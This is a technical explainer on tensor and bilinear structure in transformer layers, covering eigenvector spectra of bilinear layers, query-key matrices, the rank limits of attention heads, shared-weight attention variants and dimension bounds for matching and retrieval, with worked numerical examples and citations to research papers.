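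Gated layers remain the default in deployed models, according to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026). An experiment by Pearce and colleagues suggests that a gated model may be convertible to a bilinear one through further training, although the survey says that a bilinear layer requires training a model from scratch. They took TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with SwiGLU layers, and gradually made $\sigma$ linear over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was only about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept its gates, and the gap was still shrinking.

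### The spectra of trained layers

If a typical map needs millions of products, it may seem surprising that 16,384 are enough for a useful layer. One possible reason is that trained layers don't need anything like an arbitrary map. Pearce and colleagues tested this by choosing an output direction and collecting all the weights that contribute to it into a single matrix $Q$. Only the symmetric part of $Q$ matters, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1 with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the output in that direction is

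$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2$$

The eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the largest magnitudes are the input directions that matter most. In a network that classified handwritten digits, each digit had 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction were far from zero. Keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities (dot products after scaling the vectors to length 1) of 0.8 to 0.9.

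For language models, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They analyzed three bilinear transformers with 33 million to 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its strength with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

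The factored form did not guarantee this result, because even the smallest of the three models, with a width of 512, had 2,048 products per layer, enough for $Q$ to have full rank in any one direction. But a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variation, so two eigenvectors are far from a complete description.

The result also depends heavily on how the features are found. In one model, Pearce and colleagues trained a series of autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before. Between the shortest and longest runs, the average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. In the digit classifiers, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of important eigenvalues. Some of the low rank may therefore come from the training method rather than the task.

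Low rank in each output direction also does not guarantee low rank for the whole tensor, because different outputs can use different eigenvectors. If each of 4,096 independent outputs needed two eigenvectors of its own, the layer would need up to 8,192 products, which is still well within 16,384.

### Binding at a single position

A feed-forward layer can multiply only information at a single position, however large $r$ is, so an attention head must first bring together information from different words.

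The multiplication also has to happen before the name-role pairs mix. If heads first add up both names and both roles at the full stop, multiplying the names by the roles gives all four possible pairs, regardless of who loves whom. Instead, a head at Bob's position could attend to "loves" and add a vector that marks Bob as the object. The feed-forward layer at that position could multiply Bob's name vector by this role vector, and a later head could copy the result to the full stop. A transformer could also skip the multiplication by using different heads for subjects and objects, as in the role-matrix method, so tracking roles is not evidence that a model's feed-forward layers bind them to names.

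The closest thing to direct evidence is a circuit that Pearce and colleagues found in their model trained on children's stories. When the current word is a negation such as "not", the circuit can shift the model's next-word predictions from negative words such as "bad" to positive words such as "good". The weights resemble an AND gate. The negation features and the negative-sentiment features interact strongly with each other but hardly at all with themselves, so both must be present to produce the output.

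The eigenvalues fit this description. For two perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1,

$$(a \cdot x)(b \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}\cdot x\right)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}\cdot x\right)^2$$

A pure product of two features has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. The circuit's two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. A single eigenvector gives the square of one dot product, which can include the product of two features only along with their individual squares. Features that one eigenvector predicts well are therefore weaker evidence of multiplication between separate features.

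The circuit binds a sentiment to a negation in a limited sense. Positive and negative sentiment features interact with negation in opposite directions, so the sign of the output depends on which sentiment "not" applies to. But the filler is little more than a single number, whereas binding names to roles would require the same operation to work for many different fillers. Pearce and colleagues also say they cherry-picked the example, and the two main eigenvectors predict the output feature with a correlation of only 0.66 across all inputs.

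Gated layers in larger models contain many candidates for binding but no clear cases. Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights of 12 language models with up to 9 billion parameters and compared the two directions that each neuron reads with the one it writes. Some neurons read one direction, write roughly the same direction, and use an unrelated direction as the gate. For instance, such a neuron could strengthen the prediction "review" only when the model is predicting a verb. The neuron multiplies content by context but writes the result in the content's own direction, so the result doesn't record which context the content came with.

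A neuron that binds two things would more plausibly read two unrelated directions and write a third. But Gerstner and Schütze found that many neurons read two nearly perpendicular directions that represent the same concept. In this pattern, which they call *double checking*, the neuron responds strongly only when two separate signs of the concept are present. Weights alone therefore cannot reliably identify neurons that bind two things.

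## How a query-key product scores a pair without storing its tensor product

A feed-forward layer multiplies two projections of the same position's vector, while an attention head multiplies projections of two different positions' vectors and sums the products into one score. This score is a weighted sum of all $d^2$ entries in the tensor product of the two vectors, although the head never computes those entries.

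### The score as an inner product

Let $x$ be the residual stream at the position that is attending, and $y$ the residual stream at a position it might attend to. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score is the dot product of the query $W_Q x$ and the key $W_K y$. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the query-key matrix,

$$(W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y) = x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y = x^\top M y$$

Writing out the matrix multiplication gives

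$$x^\top M y = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\, x_i y_j = \langle M,\; x y^\top \rangle$$

The products $x_i y_j$ are the entries of the tensor product. The angle brackets denote the inner product of two matrices, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, as the dot product does for vectors. $M$ therefore holds one weight for each entry of the tensor product, and the score is a single number, the weighted sum of those $d^2$ entries.

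For example, take a model of width 2 and a head of width 1, with $W_Q = (1, 1)$ and $W_K = (2, -1)$. If $x = (3, 1)$ and $y = (2, 1)$, the query is 4, the key is 3 and the score is 12. The long way round uses

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x y^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and gives 12 − 3 + 4 − 1 = 12. The vector $y = (3, 3)$ also has a key of 3 and a score of 12, although its tensor product with $x$ has the rows (9, 9) and (3, 3). No later step could recover the table from the score, but the head only needs to know which positions match best.

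Computing queries and keys first saves a lot of arithmetic. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one head in the running example needs about 1.05 billion multiplications to compute its queries and keys, then 128 for each of the 500,500 pairs of positions, which adds 64 million. Forming the tensor product of every pair would take 8.4 trillion multiplications. If the head instead used $M$ directly, multiplying each $x$ by $M$ once and then taking dot products of width 4,096, it would need 18.8 billion. Elhage and colleagues use the combined matrix for analysis but warn that running a model this way would be "horribly inefficient".

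The identity also shows how a score depends on the features in the residual stream. If $x$ is a sum of features $a_s$ and $y$ is a sum of features $b_t$, the score is the sum of $a_s^\top M b_t$ over all pairs of features. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) uses this sum to explain attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with features from sparse autoencoders. In one example, the prompt mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two pairs of features contribute to the relevant scores: a "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other.

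The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the names of aunts and uncles, are weak. A single product of two projections could not produce this pattern, because $(a_1 + a_2)(b_1 + b_2)$ contains $a_1 b_2$ and $a_2 b_1$ as well as the two wanted terms, so the interactions have rank at least 2. In a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-name feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of the heads. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally", so the match between these features affects its answer.

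### Rank and weights

$M$ cannot be just any matrix. If $w_p$ is row $p$ of $W_Q$ and $u_p$ is row $p$ of $W_K$, then

$$M = \sum_{p=1}^{d_h} w_p u_p^\top$$

Each term is an outer product, which has rank 1, so the sum has rank at most $d_h$. The score is the sum of the products $(w_p \cdot x)(u_p \cdot y)$, which is the factored form of a bilinear layer with 128 products and one output. An unrestricted output can need 4,096 products, 32 times as many. Whether 128 products are enough depends on how many items the head has to tell apart.

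The weights needed for the scores at the running sizes are:

| | Factored, head width 128 | Unrestricted $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 1.05 million | 16.8 million |
| 32 heads | 33.6 million | 537 million |

The factored form has 1/16 as many weights as $M$, not 1/32, because it needs a thin matrix on each side. If the head width were half the model width or more, factoring would save nothing. Each head also has 16,384 redundant weights, because multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible 128-by-128 matrix and $W_K$ by the transpose of its inverse leaves $M$ unchanged. In the real Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each key matrix, so a layer has only 21 million query and key weights.

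*Multi-matrix Factorization Attention* (2024) treats an unfactored version, Fully Parameterized Bilinear Attention, as the upper limit on the capacity of such heads, and describes ordinary attention as a low-rank decomposition of it. The unfactored version is impractical because it needs 537 million weights per layer for the scores alone, so fifteen layers would have as many weights as all of Llama 3.1 8B.

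### What several heads add together

A transformer layer sums its heads' outputs, not their scores. Implementations usually concatenate the heads' output vectors and multiply the result by a single output matrix. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) shows that this is the same as multiplying each head's vector by its own block of the matrix and summing the results.

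Suppose a layer added the scores instead. Then

$$\sum_h x^\top M_h\, y = x^\top \Big(\sum_h M_h\Big)\, y$$

which is the score of one wider head. Its query is the 32 queries joined end to end, and its key is the 32 keys joined in the same order. This head would have a width of 4,096, so its matrix could have full rank. But it would have only one set of attention weights, and it would use 33.6 million numbers to specify a matrix with 16.8 million entries.

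Real heads don't merge this way because each applies softmax to its own scores. For example, at the full stop of "Ann loves Bob", one head might score subjects highly and another objects. If their scores for the three words are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4), each head puts 96% of its weight on the right name. Each then applies its own value and output matrices, so the full stop receives approximately $A\,\text{Ann} + B\,\text{Bob}$, as in the role-matrix method. Adding the scores before softmax would give (4, 0, 4), with about half the weight on each name. A single head with combined value and output matrix $C$ would then write about half of $C(\text{Ann} + \text{Bob})$ for both "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann".

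Several heads can also share one comparison. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the query and key matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into rank-1 components. The score is then a sum of contributions from pairs of one query component and one key component. In one layer, a single pair produced much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing its query component sharply reduced this attention in all of them, while removing any other query component had no visible effect.

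Like Llama 3, the model rotates queries and keys by position, so one pair of components can raise the scores of nearby tokens and lower those of distant ones. The heads that share the comparison seem to copy information from largely different directions of the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this lets the model copy more information than a single head could read, though they describe the evidence as weak.

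### Sharing weights across heads

Stacking the 32 query-key matrices produces a three-way tensor with 32 × 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 537 million. Ordinary attention factors each slice separately, so it saves no further space when different heads use the same directions.

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, found signs of such overlap in BERT, an early transformer with a width of 768 and 12 heads of width 64 in each layer. The matrices of single heads can have rank at most 64, and on average they were not low-rank relative to that limit. But a third of the 768 dimensions captured nearly all the energy (the sum of the squared singular values) of $\sum_h M_h$, the matrix of the merged head above. If the heads had used separate directions about equally, capturing that much energy would have taken most of the 768 dimensions. However, heads with large entries count more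 in this measure, so it does not show that every head overlaps with the others.

Cordonnier and colleagues therefore let all heads share one pair of projections. Each head has its own list of weights for adding up the products, so the scores of all the heads are

$$D\,(Lx \circ Ry)$$

with one row of $D$ per head. This is a bilinear layer whose outputs are scores. Ordinary attention is the special case where $D$ assigns each product to exactly one head. In their experiments, sharing reduced the size of the query and key projections by a factor of 4 without loss of accuracy.

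Grouped-query attention shares whole key matrices. *Multi-head latent attention*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, shares a compressed version of $y$. A matrix $W_D$ reduces $y$ to a vector of $d_c$ numbers, and each head expands this vector into a key with its own matrix $U_h$:

$$M_h = W_{Q,h}^\top\, U_h\, W_D$$

The model stores only the compressed vector for each past token, and it can multiply $U_h$ into the query matrix in advance. All heads read $y$ through the same $d_c$ directions, and the rank of each $M_h$ is at most the smaller of $d_h$ and $d_c$.

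*TransMLA* (2025) shows that grouped keys can take this form too. The eight keys in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B together depend on at most 1,024 directions of the input, so a compressed vector of width 1,024 can reproduce them exactly. The latent version is more flexible because each head can form its own 128 combinations of the 1,024 directions, while with grouped keys the four heads in a group share the same 128.

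*Tucker attention* also compresses the differences between heads. Klein, Kusch and colleagues (2026), in *Tucker Attention*, write each head's matrix as

$$M_h = U_2 \Big( \sum_{a=1}^{r_1} m_{ha}\, C_a \Big)\, U_3^\top$$

All heads share $U_2$, which has $r_2$ columns, $U_3$, which has $r_3$, and $r_1$ small matrices $C_a$, each $r_2$ by $r_3$. Only the weights $m_{ha}$ differ from head to head. With 8 small matrices of 128 by 128, the 32 heads of the running example would together need 1.18 million weights for their scores, slightly more than one ordinary head. However, all the heads would use the same 128 directions of $x$ and the same 128 of $y$, while ordinary heads can each use a different 128, for up to 4,096 in total.

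Klein and colleagues prove that ordinary, grouped-query and latent attention are all special cases of this form, and that none of the three compresses the differences between heads. They also trained versions of a Llama 3 model with about a billion parameters on web text. The weights here include the value and output matrices, and the numbers in brackets are $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$:

| Attention | Weights (MB) | Stored keys and values (MB) | Validation loss |
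|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 268 | 268 | 2.55 |
| Grouped-query, 8 key-value heads | 168 | 67 | 2.61 |
| Latent, width 128 | 93.3 | 16.7 | 2.68 |
| Tucker (32, 128, 128) | 33.5 | 16.7 | 2.65 |
| Tucker (32, 64, 64) | 12.6 | 8.4 | 2.69 |

The larger Tucker version used about a third as many weights as latent attention and the same storage, and did slightly better. Klein and colleagues call its results competitive, but its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 11% higher than with ordinary attention. The Tucker models were also smaller overall, so the test doesn't show how well they would do if other layers used the saved weights.

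*Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses tensor products to shrink the stored keys and values. One token's keys for all heads form a table, with 32 rows and 128 columns at the running sizes. The layer builds this table as a sum of a few outer products, each of a 32-wide vector and a 128-wide vector computed from the token, and the model stores only these vectors. With two outer products for the keys and two for the values, that takes 4 × (32 + 128) = 640 numbers per token, compared with 8,192 for ordinary heads and 2,048 for Llama's grouped heads. The tensor product connects heads with the entries of a key, and neither factor is a role or a filler.

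### Whether attention binds

Dhayalkar (2026) argues in *Attention as Binding* that attention is an approximate vector-symbolic operation. In this interpretation, queries and keys represent roles, values represent fillers, attention performs a soft form of binding and unbinding, and the residual stream superposes the results.

The algebra gives this reading some support. Suppose a network bound each value to its key and added up the outer products:

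$$T = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top, \qquad T q = \sum_j v_j\, (k_j \cdot q)$$

Multiplying $T$ by a query is the approximate unbinding described earlier, with the query as the role vector. A head computes the same sum, except that softmax first turns the scores $k_j \cdot q$ into weights. (Linear attention leaves out the softmax and can store $T$ itself.)

Softmax can also remove most of the cross-talk. In the toy tensor product for "Ann loves Bob", unbinding with the object role returned three times Bob plus twice loves plus Ann. If the keys are the three role vectors and the query is five times the object role, the scores are 15, 10 and 5, and softmax puts 99.3% of the weight on Bob. The subject role would not work as a query, because it has the same dot product with all three keys. But a head computes queries and keys with different matrices, so its query for subjects can be a multiple of the exact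 unbinding vector, (1, −1, 0).

The objection is that a head finds an existing pairing and never multiplies a value by a key. A key and a value are paired only because the head computes both from the residual stream at the same position, which the score then selects. The head's output doesn't record the role either. If a head retrieves Ann for a subject query and later for an object query, it writes the same vector both times, provided Ann's value is the same.

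A toy experiment shows that an attention head can retrieve a label joined to its identifying codes only by addition. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained a single head on sets of 16 vectors, each the sum of two codes, a label and noise. Another vector contained the codes of one of the 16 in a different linear form, and the head had to return the matching label. It reached 99% accuracy in most settings. Addition was enough because each position held only one label, and the key matrix could extract the codes while the value matrix extracted the label.

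The two readings differ most clearly when one position holds several pairs. With a tensor product, unbinding the same matrix $T$ gives Ann for the role "subject" and Bob for "object". In a head, the query changes only the weight on each position, not the value $v_j$. If the full stop holds both names, a head that attends only to the full stop retrieves the same mixture of them whether its query concerns the subject or the object.

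They also predict different errors. Dhayalkar predicts that interference will grow with the number and similarity of the bindings in a superposition, and that models will reason more consistently when their keys are nearly orthogonal and their attention is concentrated on few tokens. Confused or swapped variables would suggest poor separation between roles and fillers. Dhayalkar proposes ways to measure all this but reports no experiments. If position holds the pairs together, adding pairs at new positions causes no cross-talk in storage, because each value stays separate. Errors should arise when a wrong position scores almost as high as the right one, or when several pairs share a position.

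Evidence from a large model fits the positional account well, though it doesn't rule out Dhayalkar's. Lee and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with nine items in lettered boxes, such as jam in box Z, and asked which box held one of them. They studied nine heads that often attended from the end of the prompt to the correct letter. In the query-key space, two or three dimensions encoded the order in which the pairs appeared, and another nine or ten encoded the item's identity. Swapping either part between the correct letter's key and another letter's key moved some of the attention to the other letter. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

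The key at the letter Z therefore contains information about jam. Dhayalkar could call jam the role and Z the filler. But the information about jam comes from another token, so an earlier layer must have copied it to Z's position. These heads use a pairing that the model has already made, and the experiment provides no evidence that the model made it by multiplication. A stricter test would use a text whose pairs all end up at one position. If a model can answer questions about each pair from that position alone, it must separate them with different heads for different roles, or with a feed-forward layer after the attention.

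## How much rank a matching task needs

A query-key matrix of rank 128 uses only 128 directions of each vector it compares. This limits a head that has to compare arbitrary vectors, such as random points in 4,096 dimensions, because every direction carries some of the information. Several theorems show that narrow heads do badly on such tasks. A head that only has to recognize pairs from a fixed list, such as countries and their capitals, needs just enough dimensions to tell the items on the list apart, which can be very few.

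### Arbitrary attention patterns

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proves that a single head of width $n$ or more can produce any pattern of positive attention weights on a given text of $n$ tokens if the token vectors are linearly independent. Independence guarantees that some matrix turns the first token's vector into the first one-hot vector, the second token's into the second, and so on. The query-key matrix can then give every pair of tokens any score. The proof sets each score to the logarithm of the desired weight, which softmax turns back into the weight.

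Narrower heads cannot produce every attention pattern. In the paper's example, a model of width 1 has two tokens with vectors 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever the weights are, so both tokens score 0 and it attends to them equally, which rules out a 75 to 25 split.

Counting ranks gives a similar result when the model is wide and only its heads are narrow. The table of scores for all pairs of tokens has rank at most $d_h$, the head width. Adding a constant to all of one token's scores doesn't change its attention weights, and adding such constants changes the rank by at most 1, even if each token has a different one. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens should put 99% of its weight on itself and divide the rest evenly among the others. The scores must then form a multiple of the identity matrix plus constants of this kind, which has rank at least 999, so a head of width 128 cannot produce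 this pattern exactly.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore recommend making heads as wide as the text is long, however many heads there are. They tested this on BERT-style models, which spent most of their pre-training on texts of 128 tokens. The scores are for answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI):

| Model width | Heads | Head width | Weights | SQuAD (F1) | MNLI (%) |
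|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 336 million | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 336 million | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 32 | 336 million | 90.45 | 84.4 |
| 512 | 8 | 32 | 130 million | 88.53 | 82.5 |
| 512 | 8 | 64 | 142 million | 89.51 | 83.4 |
| 512 | 8 | 128 | 168 million | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 512 | 8 | 256 | 218 million | 90.33 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 32 | 128 | 319 million | 90.95 | 84.9 |

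In the wider models, which all have the same number of weights, narrower heads did slightly worse. In the others, wider heads did better but also had more weights, so the gain may not come from rank. The SQuAD scores also don't fit the theorem, which suggests little benefit beyond a head width of 128. Widening heads from 64 to 128 raised the score by only 0.09, while widening them from 128 to 256 raised it by 0.73.

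### Finding the nearest vector

A network can often manage with approximate attention weights. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) proves that low rank can seriously limit an attention layer even when approximation is allowed. In the paper's task, the layer receives a unit vector $y$ and several candidate unit vectors, and has to return the candidate nearest to $y$.

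One full-rank head is enough. For vectors of length 1,

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x \cdot y$$

so the nearest candidate is the one with the largest dot product. If the query-key matrix is a large multiple of the identity, softmax puts nearly all the weight on that candidate, however many there are.

For heads of rank $r$, the proof uses just two candidates, which are orthogonal to each other but otherwise random. Let $H$ be the number of heads and $\varepsilon$ the mean squared error. Always returning the average of the two candidates gives an error of 0.5, so only smaller errors are of interest. Amsel and colleagues prove that the error is at least $\varepsilon$ in either of two cases. The first concerns high accuracy, with $r \le d-3$ and $\varepsilon \le c/(d+1)$:

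$$H \le C \cdot 2^{\,d-(r+1)\log_2(2d/r)}$$

The second concerns moderate accuracy in high dimensions, with $d \ge 5$ and $\varepsilon \ge c'/(d-2e^2r)$:

$$H \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2e}\cdot\frac{d}{r+C'/\varepsilon}\right)^{C'/\varepsilon}$$

The constants $c$, $c'$, $C$ and $C'$ don't depend on the sizes, but the theorem does not give their values. At $d$ = 4,096 and $r$ = 128, the exponent in the first bound is 4,096 − 129 × 6 = 3,322, so a layer would need more than $C \cdot 2^{3322}$ heads, or about $C \cdot 10^{1000}$, to get the error below $c/4097$. The second bound is much milder. Amsel and colleagues summarize it as roughly $(d/r)^{1/\varepsilon}$ heads, so halving the error squares the number of heads.

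A rough calculation shows why narrow heads perform poorly. The right choice between $x_1$ and $x_2$ depends on the sign of $(x_1 - x_2)\cdot y$, which is a sum of 4,096 products. The sum of only 128 of them, computed by one head, has the correct sign about 56% of the time. Thirty-two heads could cover all the products between them, but each applies softmax separately, so the layer adds 32 outputs that are each only slightly more accurate than chance.

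The proof makes this precise with harmonic analysis, which splits functions on a sphere into components of increasing frequency. The correct choice flips abruptly as $y$ moves, so a large share of it lies in high-frequency components. It also depends equally on all directions, while a head of rank $r$ depends on only $r$ directions of the candidates and can match only a small fraction of those components. The result covers a broad class of heads, including ones with rotary position encodings like Llama's, because the proof doesn't restrict how each head computes its weights from $y$ and the $r$ directions.

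The first bound gives no information once $r$ reaches about half of $d$. A second theorem covers higher ranks, for a version of the task that adds a fixed offset to each candidate's squared distance. Unless the heads' output weights are enormous, the number of heads must grow exponentially with $d - r$, even when $r = 0.99d$. This theorem also requires high accuracy, since a squared error above 1/20 counts as a failure even though the candidates have length $d^2$.

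Adding a second layer reduces the rank each head needs, at least with two candidates. Amsel and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer in which many random rank-1 heads each vote for a candidate and the second layer finds the winner. It needs on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ heads, and extra dimensions that label the candidates so the second layer can count the votes. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no low-rank transformer of fixed size can solve the task for every number of candidates.

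In their experiments, transformers of width 64 had to find the farthest of 16 points. Among one-layer models, only those with full-rank heads learned the task accurately, and even 128 heads of rank 32 failed. The full-rank heads learned almost exactly the construction above, with a large negative multiple of the identity because the target was the farthest point. With three or five layers, low-rank models did better, but still clearly worse than full-rank ones.

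### Full rank with fewer weights

*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (Kuang, Amsel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bottleneck in *in-context regression*. Each prompt lists random points $x_i$ with their values $w \cdot x_i$ for a hidden vector $w$, and the model must predict the value for a new point. The model cannot memorize $w$ because it changes with every prompt. Six-layer transformers with eight heads failed unless the head width was close to the number of entries in each point.

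A full-rank matrix does not have to be dense. Kuang and colleagues replaced the usual low-rank query-key matrix with a *block tensor-train* matrix. At width 4,096, the simplest version works as follows:

1. It splits the vector into 64 blocks of 64 entries and multiplies each block by its own 64-by-64 matrix.
2. It regroups the results so that each new block contains one entry from every old block.
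3. It multiplies each new block by another 64-by-64 matrix and puts the entries in their final order.

The two sets of small matrices have 2 × 64 × 64² = 524,288 weights, half as many as an ordinary head of width 128 uses for its scores. Yet the combined matrix can have the full rank of 4,096, and it can equal the identity, which the nearest-neighbor task requires. However, each comparison between two positions takes 4,096 multiplications instead of 128.

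Kuang and colleagues also tried sums of low-rank matrices at several scales. One low-rank matrix covers the whole vector, the next level has a separate one for each half, the next for each quarter, and so on. With eight levels of rank-16 matrices, a head has as many weights as an ordinary head of width 128, but its rank can reach 16 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128) = 4,080.

On in-context regression, standard attention with eight heads failed even at a model width of 512, where each head is 64 wide. A single full-rank head learned the task at 512, and eight block tensor-train heads learned it at 256. A single head also has full rank at 256, so the comparison suggests using several heads helps as well. In one timing test on a small model, the block tensor-train heads made training 1.35 times slower but reached a lower error in the same time.

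### One partner for each item

In the second kind of task, there are $m$ items, each with one partner among them, and the head has to give each item's partner a higher score than any other item. Assume for now that the items' vectors are linearly independent. The query and key matrices can then send each item to any point in the head's space, so the only question is how many dimensions that space needs.

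Two are enough for any number of items. Place the keys at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and give each item a query at the same point as its partner's key. The right match scores 1, and the best wrong one, at a neighboring point, scores $\cos(2\pi/m)$. The margin is therefore

$$1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{m} \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{m^2}$$

For $m$ = 1,000, the margin is 0.00002. To put 99% of the weight on the right match when all the items are present, the head would have to multiply its scores by about 268,000. Rounding would also spoil the result, because even in float16, the more precise of the two common two-byte formats, it can change a coordinate by 0.0002, ten times the margin.

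A few more dimensions greatly increase the margin. Each item can have a different code of $r$ entries, each 1 or −1. An item's key is its own code, and its query is its partner's code. A correct match scores $r$, and a wrong match scores at most $r - 2$ because two different codes disagree in at least one entry. Ten entries give 1,024 codes, enough for 1,000 items. After scaling the codes to length 1, the margin is 0.2, which is 10,000 times the margin on the circle.

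Softmax then works well too. If all 1,024 codes are present and the head multiplies its scores by $\beta$, the right match gets a weight of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}}\right)^{10}$$

which is 99.1% for $\beta$ = 3.5. A head of width 10 can therefore put 99% of the weight on the right token out of 1,000, although dividing the last 1% evenly among the others would take a width of at least 999.

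Longer random codes give wider margins. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, uses such codes to prove that a width of order $\log m$ is enough. The probability that two random codes score more than $r/2$ is at most $e^{-r/8}$, and there are about $m^2/2$ pairs of codes. The chance that any pair exceeds $r/2$ is therefore below 1% if

$$r = 8 \ln(50 m^2)$$

This gives 142 entries for 1,000 items and 220 for a vocabulary of 128,000. If the margin is a quarter of the top score instead of half, a head of width 128 could handle about 9 million items by the same calculation. The weights work for any text made of these items, because leaving some of them out only removes wrong matches.

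### Several matches for each query

Sometimes a query should match several keys. Research on search engines covers this case, since many search engines rank documents by the dot product of a query vector and a document vector, much as a head ranks positions.

The *sign rank* of a table of right and wrong pairs is the smallest width at which every right pair can have a positive score and every wrong pair a negative one. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites two older results. If each query has at most $k$ right documents, the sign rank is at most $2k+1$, however many documents there are. If every set of $k$ documents must be the answer to some query and there are more than $3k$ documents, the sign rank is exactly $2k+1$.

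Polynomials show why so few dimensions can be enough. Number the documents and represent document $t$ by the vector $(1, t, t^2, \dots, t^{2k})$. Its dot product with a query is a polynomial in $t$ whose coefficients are the query's entries. To retrieve documents 3 and 7, the query can use the coefficients of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - (t-3)^2(t-7)^2$$

which is ½ at 3 and 7 and at most −½ at every other whole number. This polynomial has degree 4, so five dimensions are enough for $k$ = 2.

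As with the circle, the margin is tiny once the vectors are scaled to length 1. For 1,000 documents in five dimensions, Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee a margin of only about $10^{-13}$. With unlimited dimensions, the largest possible margin is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ for large $k$. If all the documents are orthogonal, a query can achieve this margin by pointing equally towards its $k$ documents. Each of those documents then scores $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the others score 0.

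Their main result is that reaching a margin of this order, with every set of $k$ out of $n$ documents retrievable, takes on the order of $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions and no more. For smaller margins, with $2\gamma$ as the margin and $C$ as a constant, they prove that

$$d \ge \frac{C\,k \log(n/k)}{\log\!\left(1 + \dfrac{2}{\gamma\sqrt{k}}\right)}$$

The required width therefore falls as the margin shrinks. For one match per query, a constant margin requires a width of order $\log n$, as with the random codes. At the circle's margin of order $1/n^2$, the bound drops to a constant.

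An earlier bound is easier to derive. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, show that the queries for two different sets of documents must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and only a limited number of them fit into the available space. This gives

$$d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

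For a million documents and a margin of 0.2, the minimum is 12 dimensions for pairs of documents and 52 for sets of ten. Weller and colleagues also list 425 dimensions for sets of 100, but the later results imply that no number of dimensions is enough, because the largest possible margin for such sets is about 0.1.

Weller and colleagues also tested how many dimensions training needs in practice. They optimized the query and document vectors directly, without a language model, until every pair of documents had a query that retrieved it. The number of documents they could handle grew roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions. Their fitted curve gives about 9,000 documents at 128 dimensions, far fewer than the geometry allows. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a training objective that treats each query-document pair separately. They needed only slightly more than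 the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents, so the earlier limit came mostly from the training objective.

### More items than dimensions

The sign codes relied on linearly independent item vectors. A residual stream of width 4,096 can hold at most 4,096 such vectors, so with a vocabulary of 128,000, a head cannot map every item to an arbitrary point.

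Adler asked how much total key width a layer needs in this case, where the total key width $D_K$ is the number of heads times the head width. For $m$ items with one partner each, the answer is of order

$$D_K \sim \frac{m \log m}{d}$$

Model width appears in the denominator because a wider model has more weights for each unit of key width. The lower bound comes from counting the $m!$ ways to assign partners. To represent any of them, the weights must store about $\log_2 m!$ bits, or 2.0 million bits for 128,000 items. Each unit of key width adds one row to a query matrix and one to a key matrix, which is 8,192 weights at model width 4,096. If each weight stores one usable bit, the layer needs a total key width of at least 243. Adler also proves a bound of the same order that assumes a fixed margin and bounded weights instead of a limit on the bits per weight.

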